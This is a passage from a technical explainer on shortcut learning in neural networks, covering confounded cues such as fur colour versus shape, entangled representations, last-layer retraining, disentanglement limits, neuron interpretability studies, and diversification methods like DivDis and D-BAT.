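The starting point has a larger effect. In the two-weight model, suppose earlier training on other pictures has set the shape weight to 0.5 and left the colour weight at zero. Shape then supplies half the required output. Training on black cats and white dogs supplies the other half and ends with weights of 0.6 for shape and 0.2 for colour. A white cat now scores 0.2, so the model labels it correctly. With the same training pictures as before, any initial shape weight above 0.375 is enough for this.

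Lim and colleagues observed the same kind of reversal in a ResNet-18 trained on cats and dogs with 5% exceptions. They measured availability by how closely a set of labels matched the directions with the largest eigenvalues. When the network started from random parameters, the shortcut labels were more available than the true ones, and the network's predictions followed the shortcut. When it started from ImageNet-pretrained parameters, the true labels were more available, and its predictions followed them more closely. This supports the view that pretraining was a major reason Kim's and Lee's results differed on completely confounded pets.

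Pretraining on ImageNet helps here because ImageNet includes labelled cats and dogs, but it doesn't necessarily make a network rely on shape first. Hermann and colleagues note that networks trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture, and so could mistake a hairless cat for an elephant. A pretrained network that labels a white cat correctly may be recognising the texture of its fur.

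## What does the ambiguity do to the network's internal representation?

A network that labels white cats as dogs may have lost the information about shape, or it may still have that information in a form that the final layer does not use. If the information is still there, an engineer who discovers the error after training may be able to fix it by retraining only the final layer with some white cats and black dogs. Otherwise, the earlier layers have to change too.

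### What counts as entangled?

In an *entangled* representation, an engineer cannot read or change one property without another, even though the two vary independently in the world. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of disentanglement. The usual idea is that in a *disentangled* representation, a change in one property of the input changes only one factor in the representation. Making a black cat white would change the colour factor but not the species factor.

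People use "entangled" for several conditions that need different tests. In *merging*, the network combines two cues into a single quantity, such as how closely an animal resembles a black cat. In *suppression*, the network represents one cue strongly and loses much of its information about the other. In *polysemanticity*, a single neuron (a unit whose activation is one number) responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

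A layer can represent two cues separately even if its neurons are polysemantic, with each responding to both cues. Suppose one neuron computes shape plus colour and another computes shape minus colour. Adding their activations gives twice the shape, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the colour. A weighted sum of activations like this is called a *direction*, and a cue can have its own direction without having its own neuron. Conversely, a layer can have neurons that are easy to describe but no direction that separates cats from dogs.

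### One direction for two cues

To see merging, take the two-weight model from earlier, in which colour ended up with twice the weight of shape, and put one hidden unit between the inputs and the output. Each training step changes the unit's incoming weights by a multiple of the shape and colour inputs, which are always (1, 2) for a black cat and (−1, −2) for a white dog. If the weights start close to zero, they therefore end up in the ratio 1:2. Apart from its overall scale, the unit computes shape plus twice the colour:

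| Picture | Shape input | Colour input | Hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Black dog | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| White cat | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| White dog | −1 | −2 | −5 |

A threshold at zero separates the black animals from the white ones, but no threshold separates the cats from the dogs, because they alternate along the scale. A single threshold can classify at most three of the four pictures correctly by species. Retraining the output layer doesn't help, because that layer can only rescale and shift the one number it receives.

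The four values are all different, so a more complicated decoder could still work out the species by learning that −3 means a white cat, but only if fur comes in exactly two shades. A dark grey cat with a colour input of 1 would give the hidden unit a value of 3, the same as a black dog. A change of shade and a change of species then have the same effect on the representation, and no decoder can tell which one occurred.

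### Why the starting weights matter

A network with more than one hidden unit can avoid complete merging, depending on its random initial weights. Each unit's incoming weights are the sum of a part in the ratio 1:2, which training changes, and a part in the ratio 2:−1, which keeps its initial value. The second part never affects the loss because it gives zero for every training picture (for a black cat, 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0).

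Suppose training ends with weights of (1.2, 1.9) for unit A and (0.8, 2.1) for unit B, again ignoring overall scale. The remainders are then 0.1 × (2, −1) for unit A and −0.1 × (2, −1) for unit B.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | 2.1 × A − 1.9 × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Black dog | 2.6 | 3.4 | −1 |
| White cat | −2.6 | −3.4 | 1 |
| White dog | −5.0 | −5.0 | −1 |

If the output layer multiplies each unit by 0.1 and adds the results, a white cat scores −0.6, as in the original model, and the network labels it a dog. The last column shows that the same two units contain enough information to identify the species of all four animals, but this output layer doesn't use it.

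The training pictures don't determine how the final layer uses the two units. The units have equal values for every black cat and every white dog, so any pair of output weights that adds up to 0.2 fits the labels perfectly, including (0.1, 0.1) and (2.1, −1.9). These pairs would give different outputs for a white cat, but the training set has none, so the original ambiguity reappears in the final layer.

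Larger initial weights preserve more usable information about shape because they leave larger remainders. If the remainders were ten times smaller, recovering the species would take output weights of about 20.1 and −19.9, which would magnify any noise in the units about ten times as much. Weight decay has a similar effect to small initial weights, because it shrinks the remainders and training restores only the part in the ratio 1:2.

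This calculation is exact only for weights that receive the two inputs directly. In a deep network, the cues first pass through many nonlinear layers, so we need experiments to measure how much information survives.

### Measuring what training keeps

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this directly. Their main dataset contained 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the pictures by one of these three cues. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a *decoder*, to recover each cue from the activations in the upper layers. A cue is *decodable* from a layer if the decoder can recover it from that layer's activations on new pictures.

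The researchers trained the decoders on pictures in which the cues varied independently, so many were conflicting images. This was necessary because, with only black cats and white dogs, a decoder for species could score 100% by reading colour.

Even before training, decoders could identify all three cues well above chance. Colour was the easiest, with perfect accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, followed by shape and then texture. In a second dataset, each picture showed a large letter (the shape) made of many copies of a small one (the texture). Decoders identified each letter with over 60% accuracy from the same layer of an untrained AlexNet, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random weights therefore preserve a lot of information about the input, as they do in the example with two hidden units.

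Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks to classify images by one cue, with the other cues irrelevant to the label. The relevant cue became more decodable than in an untrained network, unless its decodability was already at the maximum. The irrelevant cues became less decodable but could still be decoded above chance.

In the experiment closest to the cats and dogs example, two cues matched the label in every picture. When the cues were colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape much less so. When they were shape and texture, shape was more decodable than texture. The order was the same in ResNet-50, and it was also the order before training.

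In some layers, the losing cue became less decodable than it had been before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. This happened to shape in two of the AlexNet layers Hermann and Lampinen tested and in the final pooled layer of ResNet-50, and to texture in one AlexNet layer when texture was paired with shape. Such a loss wouldn't occur in the example with two hidden units, because ordinary training doesn't change the remainders. Weight decay could cause one, and Hermann and Lampinen used it, but they didn't test whether it was responsible.

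In another experiment, one cue always matched the label and a second matched it to varying degrees. The network suppressed the second cue by about the same amount across most of the range of correlations. The second cue became slightly more decodable than in an untrained network only at the highest correlation tested, where the two cues were paired in 90% of pictures.

### An easy cue can displace a better one

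Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks would give up some accuracy to use an easier cue. They replaced the pictures with strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue from the first half of the string. The hard cue, in the second half, was whether exactly one of two particular digits was a one, which no linear layer can compute. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy cue did.

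A five-layer network relied on the hard cue when the easy cue was nearly useless. But when the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on the easy cue, even though the hard cue still matched the label 90% of the time. The network had only 256 training examples, and other work suggests that networks can shift to harder cues with more data, so the crossover at 80% may not generalize.

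The hidden layer showed the same shift. Decoders could recover the easy cue fairly well even when it didn't predict the label, but could recover the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders trained on 2,048 examples did little better, so the linear decoders weren't simply missing information that was encoded nonlinearly.

Decoders could still recover individual digits from either half of the string with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard cue without computing the cue. A network trained on black cats and white dogs might retain some information about edges and outlines but compute nothing that distinguishes a cat's shape from a dog's.

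A general comparison of two networks' representations can miss this kind of difference. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both an easy cue and a hard cue, its representation closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy cue alone. The easy cue accounted for most of the pattern, even though the hard cue was also present.

### Retraining only the last layer

Other experiments give a more encouraging picture. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with different degrees of confounding. They then tested it on new birds with their backgrounds, and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy in the worst group:

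| Background matches bird in training | With backgrounds | On plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained with complete confounding classified the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. The same thing happened when the background was the intended cue, with accuracy in the worst group rising from 36.1% on full pictures to 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

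These results show that the networks had learned about both cues, but a network that had merged them could pass the same test. In the example with one hidden unit, setting the colour input to zero leaves a value of 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, so a threshold at zero still separates them perfectly. The unit fails only when colour indicates the other animal. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a full picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as it would be in the linear model.

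Retraining the last layer is a stricter test. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, then froze the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer to a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. If the earlier layers had merged the cues into one direction, the new last layer could not have classified the conflicting images correctly.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | New last layer |
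|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (blond or not, confounded with gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences, confounded with negation) | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not, confounded with groups mentioned) | 55.6% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the new layer did about as well as Group DRO, which adjusts the whole network and scored 91.4% and 88.9%. In these two cases, the network's representation already contained most of the information needed, but the original last layer had given it too little weight. But average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, because the shortcut had been helping with the many pictures in which the cues agreed.

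The balanced sets contain conflicting images, such as waterbirds on land. An engineer with only pictures of black cats and white dogs has no conflicting images, so retraining the last layer on those pictures would leave the same choice between (0.1, 0.1) and (2.1, −1.9). The method therefore uses new data to select a cue that the representation already contains.

The benchmark networks could also have learned the intended cue in other ways. They all started from pretrained models, and their training sets were only partly confounded. Even CelebA, where blond men made up 1% of the pictures, contained some examples from every group.

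### How much survives complete confounding?

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 networks from random initial weights on completely confounded pictures, similar to the digit and vehicle pictures that Shah and colleagues used. The top half showed a 0 or 1. The bottom half, which the networks were meant to use, showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. As before, the networks relied on the top half, and their accuracy in the worst group was 0%.

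Fitting a new last layer to balanced data raised accuracy on 7s and 9s to 99%. Accuracy was also high for coats and dresses but much lower for cars and trucks. When the confounding was only 99% or 95%, the intended cue could be decoded with high accuracy in all three versions. A few exceptions therefore greatly changed both the representation and the answers.

As a further control, the researchers trained a network on the simple cue alone, the 0s and 1s, and then fitted a new last layer to recognise what was in the bottom half. It reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. For clothes and vehicles, this was about as good as the network trained on both cues with complete confounding, so training on both had apparently added little information about the intended cue. Features suited to telling 0 from 1 were enough to tell a coat from a dress. Only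 the 7s and 9s showed a clear sign that the network trained on both cues had learned more from the bottom half.

High decodability doesn't by itself show that a network learned a cue from its training data, since random weights or features learned for another cue may make it decodable. Hermann and Lampinen's comparison with untrained networks accounts for random weights, and this control accounts for features learned for another cue.

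Another limit is that retraining the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet network did not make it rely mainly on shape instead of texture. When a picture has the shape of one object and the texture of another, and an ordinary ResNet-50 labels it as one of the two, it picks the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on pictures with scrambled textures, but a network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%. The gain from retraining shows that the ordinary network's representation contained some information about shape that its last layer had underused.

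Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, explain when the method should work. They analysed a linear network with one hidden layer whose intended cue and shortcut each predict the label with some noise. The best fit to the training data gives the intended cue a share of

*α* = *η*ₛ² / (*η*ᵢ² + *η*ₛ²)

where *η*ᵢ² is the variance of the noise for the intended cue and *η*ₛ² is the variance for the shortcut. If the variances are 1 and 4, the intended cue gets 80% of the weight. If they are 4 and 1, it gets 20%, and a new last layer has to multiply that part of the representation by five. Because the hidden layer mixes the cues, this also magnifies the noise from the shortcut.

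Their experiments were consistent with this. They used pictures with two halves like those above, started from a pretrained network, and added noise to each cue separately. When the intended cue was noisier, training made the representation worse, so a new last layer did better on the original pretrained features than on the retrained ones. Their remedy is to identify some features without using the labels, freeze them, and train only the rest. Training on labels that favour the shortcut then can't suppress the frozen features.

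The formula also shows why complete confounding is a special case. If the labels are correct and every cat is black, both variances are zero and *α* is 0/0. The data then do not determine each cue's share, which depends on the starting weights and the scale of the inputs.

### Could a network separate the cues without labels?

If labels lead the network to merge or suppress cues, one alternative is to learn the representation without labels. Many attempts use a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers, called latent variables, and then reconstructs the picture from them. Researchers hope that one latent variable will represent shape, another colour, and so on.

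Locatello and colleagues proved that pictures alone cannot guarantee this. Suppose ear length *e* and fur darkness *d* vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define two other quantities:

*u* = (*e* + *d*)/√2 and *v* = (*e* − *d*)/√2

The variables *u* and *v* are also independent, follow the same distribution, and determine *e* and *d* exactly. So a model that generates pictures from *u* and *v* can produce exactly the same collection as one that uses *e* and *d*. But changing only the ear length changes both *u* and *v*. A representation that is disentangled for one model is therefore entangled for the other, and we can't tell from the pictures which model is right.

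The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent variables with a probability density. Infinitely many ways of mixing them make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the distribution unchanged. More unlabelled pictures don't help to identify the original variables, because the mixed variables fit the pictures equally well, just as more black cats didn't help to choose between rules.

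The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real pictures may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point and notes that some models may be naturally biased towards the right solution. Somebody still has to build in that bias, and it has to suit the data.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven datasets, and found no method that reliably disentangled the underlying properties without labels. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers could not identify them without labels for those properties.

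Both the theorem and those experiments concern properties that vary independently. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied correlated properties, such as a person's height and foot length, in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They proved that a model with independent latent variables can match correlated data perfectly only if its representation is entangled. A model with independent variables for height and foot length would generate tall people with tiny feet too often. Likewise, a model with independent variables for species and colour would generate white cats, which the training set doesn't contain, so a method that rewards matching the data would penalise that model.

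The researchers trained 4,260 models, many of them on generated pictures with correlated properties. In one set of pictures, an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. Of the 180 models trained on that set, even the one with the best disentanglement score mixed the two properties. One latent variable encoded their joint variation, and another encoded the smaller departures from it. These two variables correspond to the directions (1, 2) and (2, −1) in the example with two hidden units.

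Träuble and colleagues corrected this after training by using a few labels for the underlying properties. They also studied a method that trains on pairs of pictures that differ in only some properties, such as nearby frames of a video. In their data, however, one property always varied somewhat independently of the other. If every cat is black and every dog is white, the second latent variable has no further information to encode. Unlabelled pictures of white cats would show that the two properties can vary separately, but not which of them the label refers to.

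### Two networks that draw the same skull

The problems described so far come from gaps in the data, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that networks can have poor representations even without such gaps. They call this the *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis. A representation is *fractured* if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms. It is *entangled* if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, as when the neurons that control hair colour in an image generator also alter the leaves in the background.

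Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Researchers can display each hidden neuron's activations in the same way to see how the network builds up the picture.

One of these networks draws a roughly symmetrical skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with the same layers but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, and its picture looks identical to the original.

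In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early hidden layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of irregular patterns. When the researchers varied individual weights in the Picbreeder network, some changes opened the mouth or closed one eye while leaving the rest of the skull recognisable. In the trained network, varying any weight produced distortions with no clear meaning.

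The training data for the skull include the correct colour for every pixel position, so they have no missing cases, unlike a dataset of only black cats and white dogs. They fully determine what the network should output, but not how the network should represent the image internally. Similarly, adding white cats and black dogs can eliminate the rule of classifying by colour, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will represent species and colour separately.

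Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network would look orderly if they examined directions instead of individual neurons. They found the main directions of variation in the activations, and they also changed many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways.

The choice of pictures is a more serious problem. Visitors to Picbreeder chose the skull from pictures that its networks could already draw, so it suits the network that produced it, whereas the trained network had to reproduce it. Evolution also built the first network up gradually from a smaller one, while the trained network had its full size from the start. The comparison shows that the same output can come from very different representations, but it doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. Kumar and colleagues say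 that other training methods could produce the same disorder and that gradient descent need not always do so.

The evidence from large models is thinner. When they gave GPT-3 an addition problem about pencils, pens and erasers, it answered correctly in all three trials. With the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, it was wrong all three times. They conclude that the model used different mechanisms for the two problems. A single unreliable mechanism that some words disrupt would also explain the result, and six trials are too few to tell which explanation is right. They note that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the underlying fracture could remain. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that ordinary training systematically produces fractured, entangled representations, but reports no experiments.

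### Are individual neurons tangled?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It challenges the common view that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store unrelated concepts in the same neurons, an arrangement called *superposition*. The best-known example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

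Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes most of the confusion in InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools for studying it. With the same training data and a few later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

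These percentages depend on how researchers count weak activations and on what they treat as one function, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related text "recursive generalization". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might have thought its functions were unrelated.

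*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study, tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of its neurons raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. A short description of a neuron was enough to distinguish passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

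The result about weak activations may look less tidy in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token, or piece of text, rose about twentyfold. This is a reason to doubt that a few neurons explain each prediction, but it doesn't show that individual neurons have unrelated functions.

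*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron made the same contribution for both because they share the name John. A single fact usually depends on many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

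These studies are evidence against widespread polysemanticity. They provide much less evidence about fracture, because two neurons could each have a clear function and still belong to separate mechanisms for the same task. For instance, Kumar and colleagues' claim about counting would be compatible with a network in which some neurons only count objects and others only count animals.

A neuron that seems to detect one thing can still merge several cues. Cammarata found that smaller versions of the image network had neurons for broad concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and that larger versions had separate neurons for more specific concepts. A network trained only on black cats and white dogs can classify them without representing "black" and "cat" separately. The single hidden unit in the earlier example gives its highest value to black cats and its lowest to white dogs, so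 a researcher who examined it on the training pictures would think that high values meant black cats and low values meant white dogs. Its response of −3 to a white cat would be the first sign that it mostly tracked colour.

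## Can a learner list the rules that fit and ask which one was meant?

An engineer who wanted a cat detector could say at once that a white cat is a cat. But ordinary training returns a single rule and gives no sign that others fit the same labels, so the engineer is never asked. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, uses the term *inductive ambiguity* for cases where more than one fairly simple concept fits the data. In its example, the tank story, "tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pictures" all separate the photographs, and brightness is by far the simplest. Arbital proposes that the program should detect the ambiguity and ask the user which concept was meant, instead of choosing the simplest.

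### Questions about borderline cases

*Active learning* is the established way for a program to request labels. The program has a pool of unlabelled pictures and picks the ones whose labels it estimates will be most useful. In a common version, *uncertainty sampling*, it picks the pictures whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

Arbital explains how this kind of questioning could fail in the tank example. A program that has already learned to classify by brightness might query the user about images of intermediate brightness, which could be random fields of pixels. The user sees no tanks and answers "not a tank" each time. The program then labels only very bright pictures as tanks, and its queries never reveal that brightness is the wrong criterion.

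A network that has learned fur colour has a similar problem. It classifies white cats as dogs with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling puts them near the bottom of the list and grey animals at the top. Labelling grey animals can still help. In the two-weight model, which ended with weights of 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for colour, a light grey cat with a colour input of −0.5 scores zero. If the user labels it "cat", only weights of 1 for shape and 0 for colour fit all the labels. The model can learn these weights because it has an input for shape. A program that could only set a threshold on fur colour would move the threshold to a lighter grey.

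Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, found a similar dependence on what the network already represents. Uncertainty sampling reduced the number of labels that pretrained models needed by up to a factor of five, but it either didn't help networks without pretraining or made them worse. With pretrained models, it tended to select pictures that separated the possible tasks, such as objects against unusual backgrounds. The attributes that mattered were also much easier to decode from the pretrained models' representations.

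A more direct approach is to keep every rule that still fits and request labels only for pictures where those rules disagree. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries* (2026) describes CAL, a 1994 algorithm that does this. With the four rules for cats and dogs, CAL would request labels only for white cats and black dogs.

### Two questions for four rules

Two pictures are enough to separate the four rules:

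| User's label for a white cat | User's label for a black dog | Rule the user meant |
|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | Shape |
| dog | cat | Colour |
| dog | dog | Both required |
| cat | cat | Either suffices |

Asking about pictures at random is much slower. If the rules conflict on 1% of the pool, half white cats and half black dogs, the user would have to label 300 pictures on average to see one of each. Each answer matters more when the questions are targeted, so a user who makes a mistake 1% of the time would select the wrong rule about 2% of the time.

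The program needs more questions as the number of cues grows, but not many more if every candidate rule uses a single cue. A good question can then eliminate half the candidates, so ten questions could identify one cue among 1,024. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a similar strategy for systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. At each step, the program requests the label that would eliminate the most remaining shortcuts. This usually works well when the shortcuts disagree in varied ways, but the paper gives no worst-case guarantee.

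All of this assumes that somebody has already listed the rules. A network trained on photographs has no such list, so a program has to find the candidate rules before it can ask which one was meant.

### Several classifiers that fit the labels

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed DivDis, a two-stage method for doing this. It needs the labelled training pictures and a set of unlabelled pictures from the place where the engineer will use the classifier.

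In the first stage, DivDis trains one network with several final layers, called *heads*. Each head is a separate classifier, but they all share the earlier layers. Training minimises

Σᵢ *L*(*fᵢ*) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*fᵢ*; *fⱼ*) + λ₂ Σᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*)

*L* is the ordinary classification loss of head *fᵢ* on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit the labels. *I* is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, which is zero if the predictions are independent. *R* measures how far a head's mix of predictions on those pictures is from an expected mix, such as half cats and half dogs, and stops the head from predicting "dog" for every unlabelled picture. The two λs set the strength of the *I* and *R* penalties.

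The method aims for independent answers instead of opposite ones because a classifier and its exact opposite use the same features. To see what the loss favours, suppose the unlabelled pool has equal numbers of all four kinds of animal:

| Rules used by the two heads | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Colour and colour | 0.693 |
| One single-cue rule and one mixed rule | 0.216 |
| "Both required" and "either suffices" | 0.085 |
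| Colour and shape | 0 |

Among the four rules, colour and shape are the only pair that brings the penalty to zero, and they are the two an engineer would want to choose between.

In the second stage, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head whose predictions match the most labels. With one colour head and one shape head, labelling a single picture of a white cat would be enough to choose between them.

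The researchers tested DivDis on completely confounded versions of several standard datasets. The unlabelled pictures did include conflicting ones. The table shows accuracy in the worst group:

| Task (confounded cue) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive (smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
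| Wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up (big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences (negation) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best on every task except wavy hair, where it did worse than ordinary training. This comparison favours DivDis because the other two methods can't use unlabelled pictures. In a fairer test, the competing methods also got labelled pictures from the new source. On birds and faces, DivDis with four of these labelled pictures did better than ordinary training or last-layer retraining with 128.

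Training the networks to disagree was essential. When the researchers trained two networks independently on the birds and chose between them the same way, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. Both networks had probably learned the background, which left no good alternative to choose.

### A second network that contradicts the first

D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at about the same time, trains separate networks one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way and will probably use the easiest cue. The second minimises its own classification loss plus α times a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled pictures. For each such picture, the penalty is

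−ln[*p*₁(cat) · *p*₂(dog) + *p*₁(dog) · *p*₂(cat)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two networks' probabilities. Suppose the first network gives a white cat a 5% probability of being a cat. If the second also gives it 5%, the penalty is 2.35. If the second gives it 90%, the penalty is 0.15. The second network therefore needs a cue that works on the black cats and white dogs but gives a different answer for the white cat, and shape is one.

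The researchers proved this for two cues that they call colour and shape. If the first model uses only colour and the unlabelled examples cover all the conflicting combinations evenly, the second model uses only shape.

In experiments with completely confounded data, D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on ten coloured digits. On pictures that joined a digit to another image, it raised accuracy from 52.9% to 94.8% when the other image was a coat or dress, and from 50.0% to 73.3% when it was a car or truck. The researchers reported results for whichever of the two networks was more accurate on validation pictures, so they still needed extra information to decide which rule was intended.

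The unlabelled pictures didn't need to show the same classes. When they showed frogs, cats and other subjects instead of cars and trucks, D-BAT reached 58.0% accuracy on cars and trucks, only eight points above guessing. It reached 89.0% on coats and dresses when the unlabelled pictures showed other kinds of clothing.

### What the unlabelled pictures must contain

Neither method can work if the unlabelled pool contains only black cats and white dogs, because every classifier that fits the labels will give the same answers on that pool. The methods reduce how many conflicting pictures a person has to label, but someone still has to collect those pictures.

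The share of unlabelled pictures that conflict also matters. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proved in a simple two-dimensional example that D-BAT finds the intended rule when every unlabelled example conflicts, while a version of DivDis finds it when half of them do. D-BAT penalises agreement everywhere, even on any black cats, where both networks should agree. DivDis rewards independent answers, and colour and shape are independent only in a balanced pool.

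They found the same pattern with digits and vehicles, using the methods' published code. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the share of conflicting images moved away from each method's best value. Changing the strength of the penalty or the number of classifiers didn't make up for this. An engineer may not know what share of their unlabelled photographs conflict, and so may not know which method to use.

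Pagliardini and colleagues describe another way this method can fail. If the unlabelled pictures look different from the labelled ones, the second network can learn to tell the two sets apart. For example, if the unlabelled animals all came from a blurrier camera, the network could classify sharp pictures by colour and reverse its answers for blurry ones. This would satisfy the training objective without using shape.

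### Meaningless ways to disagree

Even a perfectly balanced pool does not guarantee useful alternatives. Suppose one head follows shape when the animal faces left and colour when it faces right, and the other does the reverse. Both heads fit every training label, because shape and colour agree there. They give opposite answers for every picture where shape and colour conflict, and if half of each group faces left, their mutual information is zero. The DivDis loss is therefore as low for this pair as for a pair in which one head always follows colour and the other always follows shape. If the user labels one white cat that faces left, the method would keep the first head, which calls white cats dogs whenever they face right.

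There are 2^100 ways to assign two labels to a hundred conflicting pictures, and a large enough network could learn any of them. Benoit and colleagues proved that even a large collection of classifiers may not include a good one. For 1,000 new pictures, there can be 1,999 classifiers that all fit the training labels, where any two of them disagree on at least half the new pictures and none does better than guessing.

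Networks tend to learn easy cues, so in practice DivDis and D-BAT are likely to find a cue such as shape rather than an arbitrary combination of cues. Both methods therefore still depend on inductive bias, but the intended cue only has to be among the easiest to learn.

Benoit and colleagues found that switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points on the birds and on a collection of household objects. The best combination also depended on the unlabelled data. With one pool, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With another pool and the same training pictures, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%.

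Training more classifiers didn't help in those experiments. D-BAT's worst-group accuracy on the birds stayed at 57.1% with two, three, four or five classifiers, even though the researchers always counted the best one. They also report that DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads.

More heads can help when the data contain several distinct cues. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures made of four smaller images, each of which predicted the label. Moving from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%, and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. Accuracy on the hardest cue, a small photograph, rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, although a network trained specifically on it could reach 68.7%. An engineer can't know how many heads to use without knowing how many cues there are, and even with enough heads, the list of rules may leave out a difficult cue.

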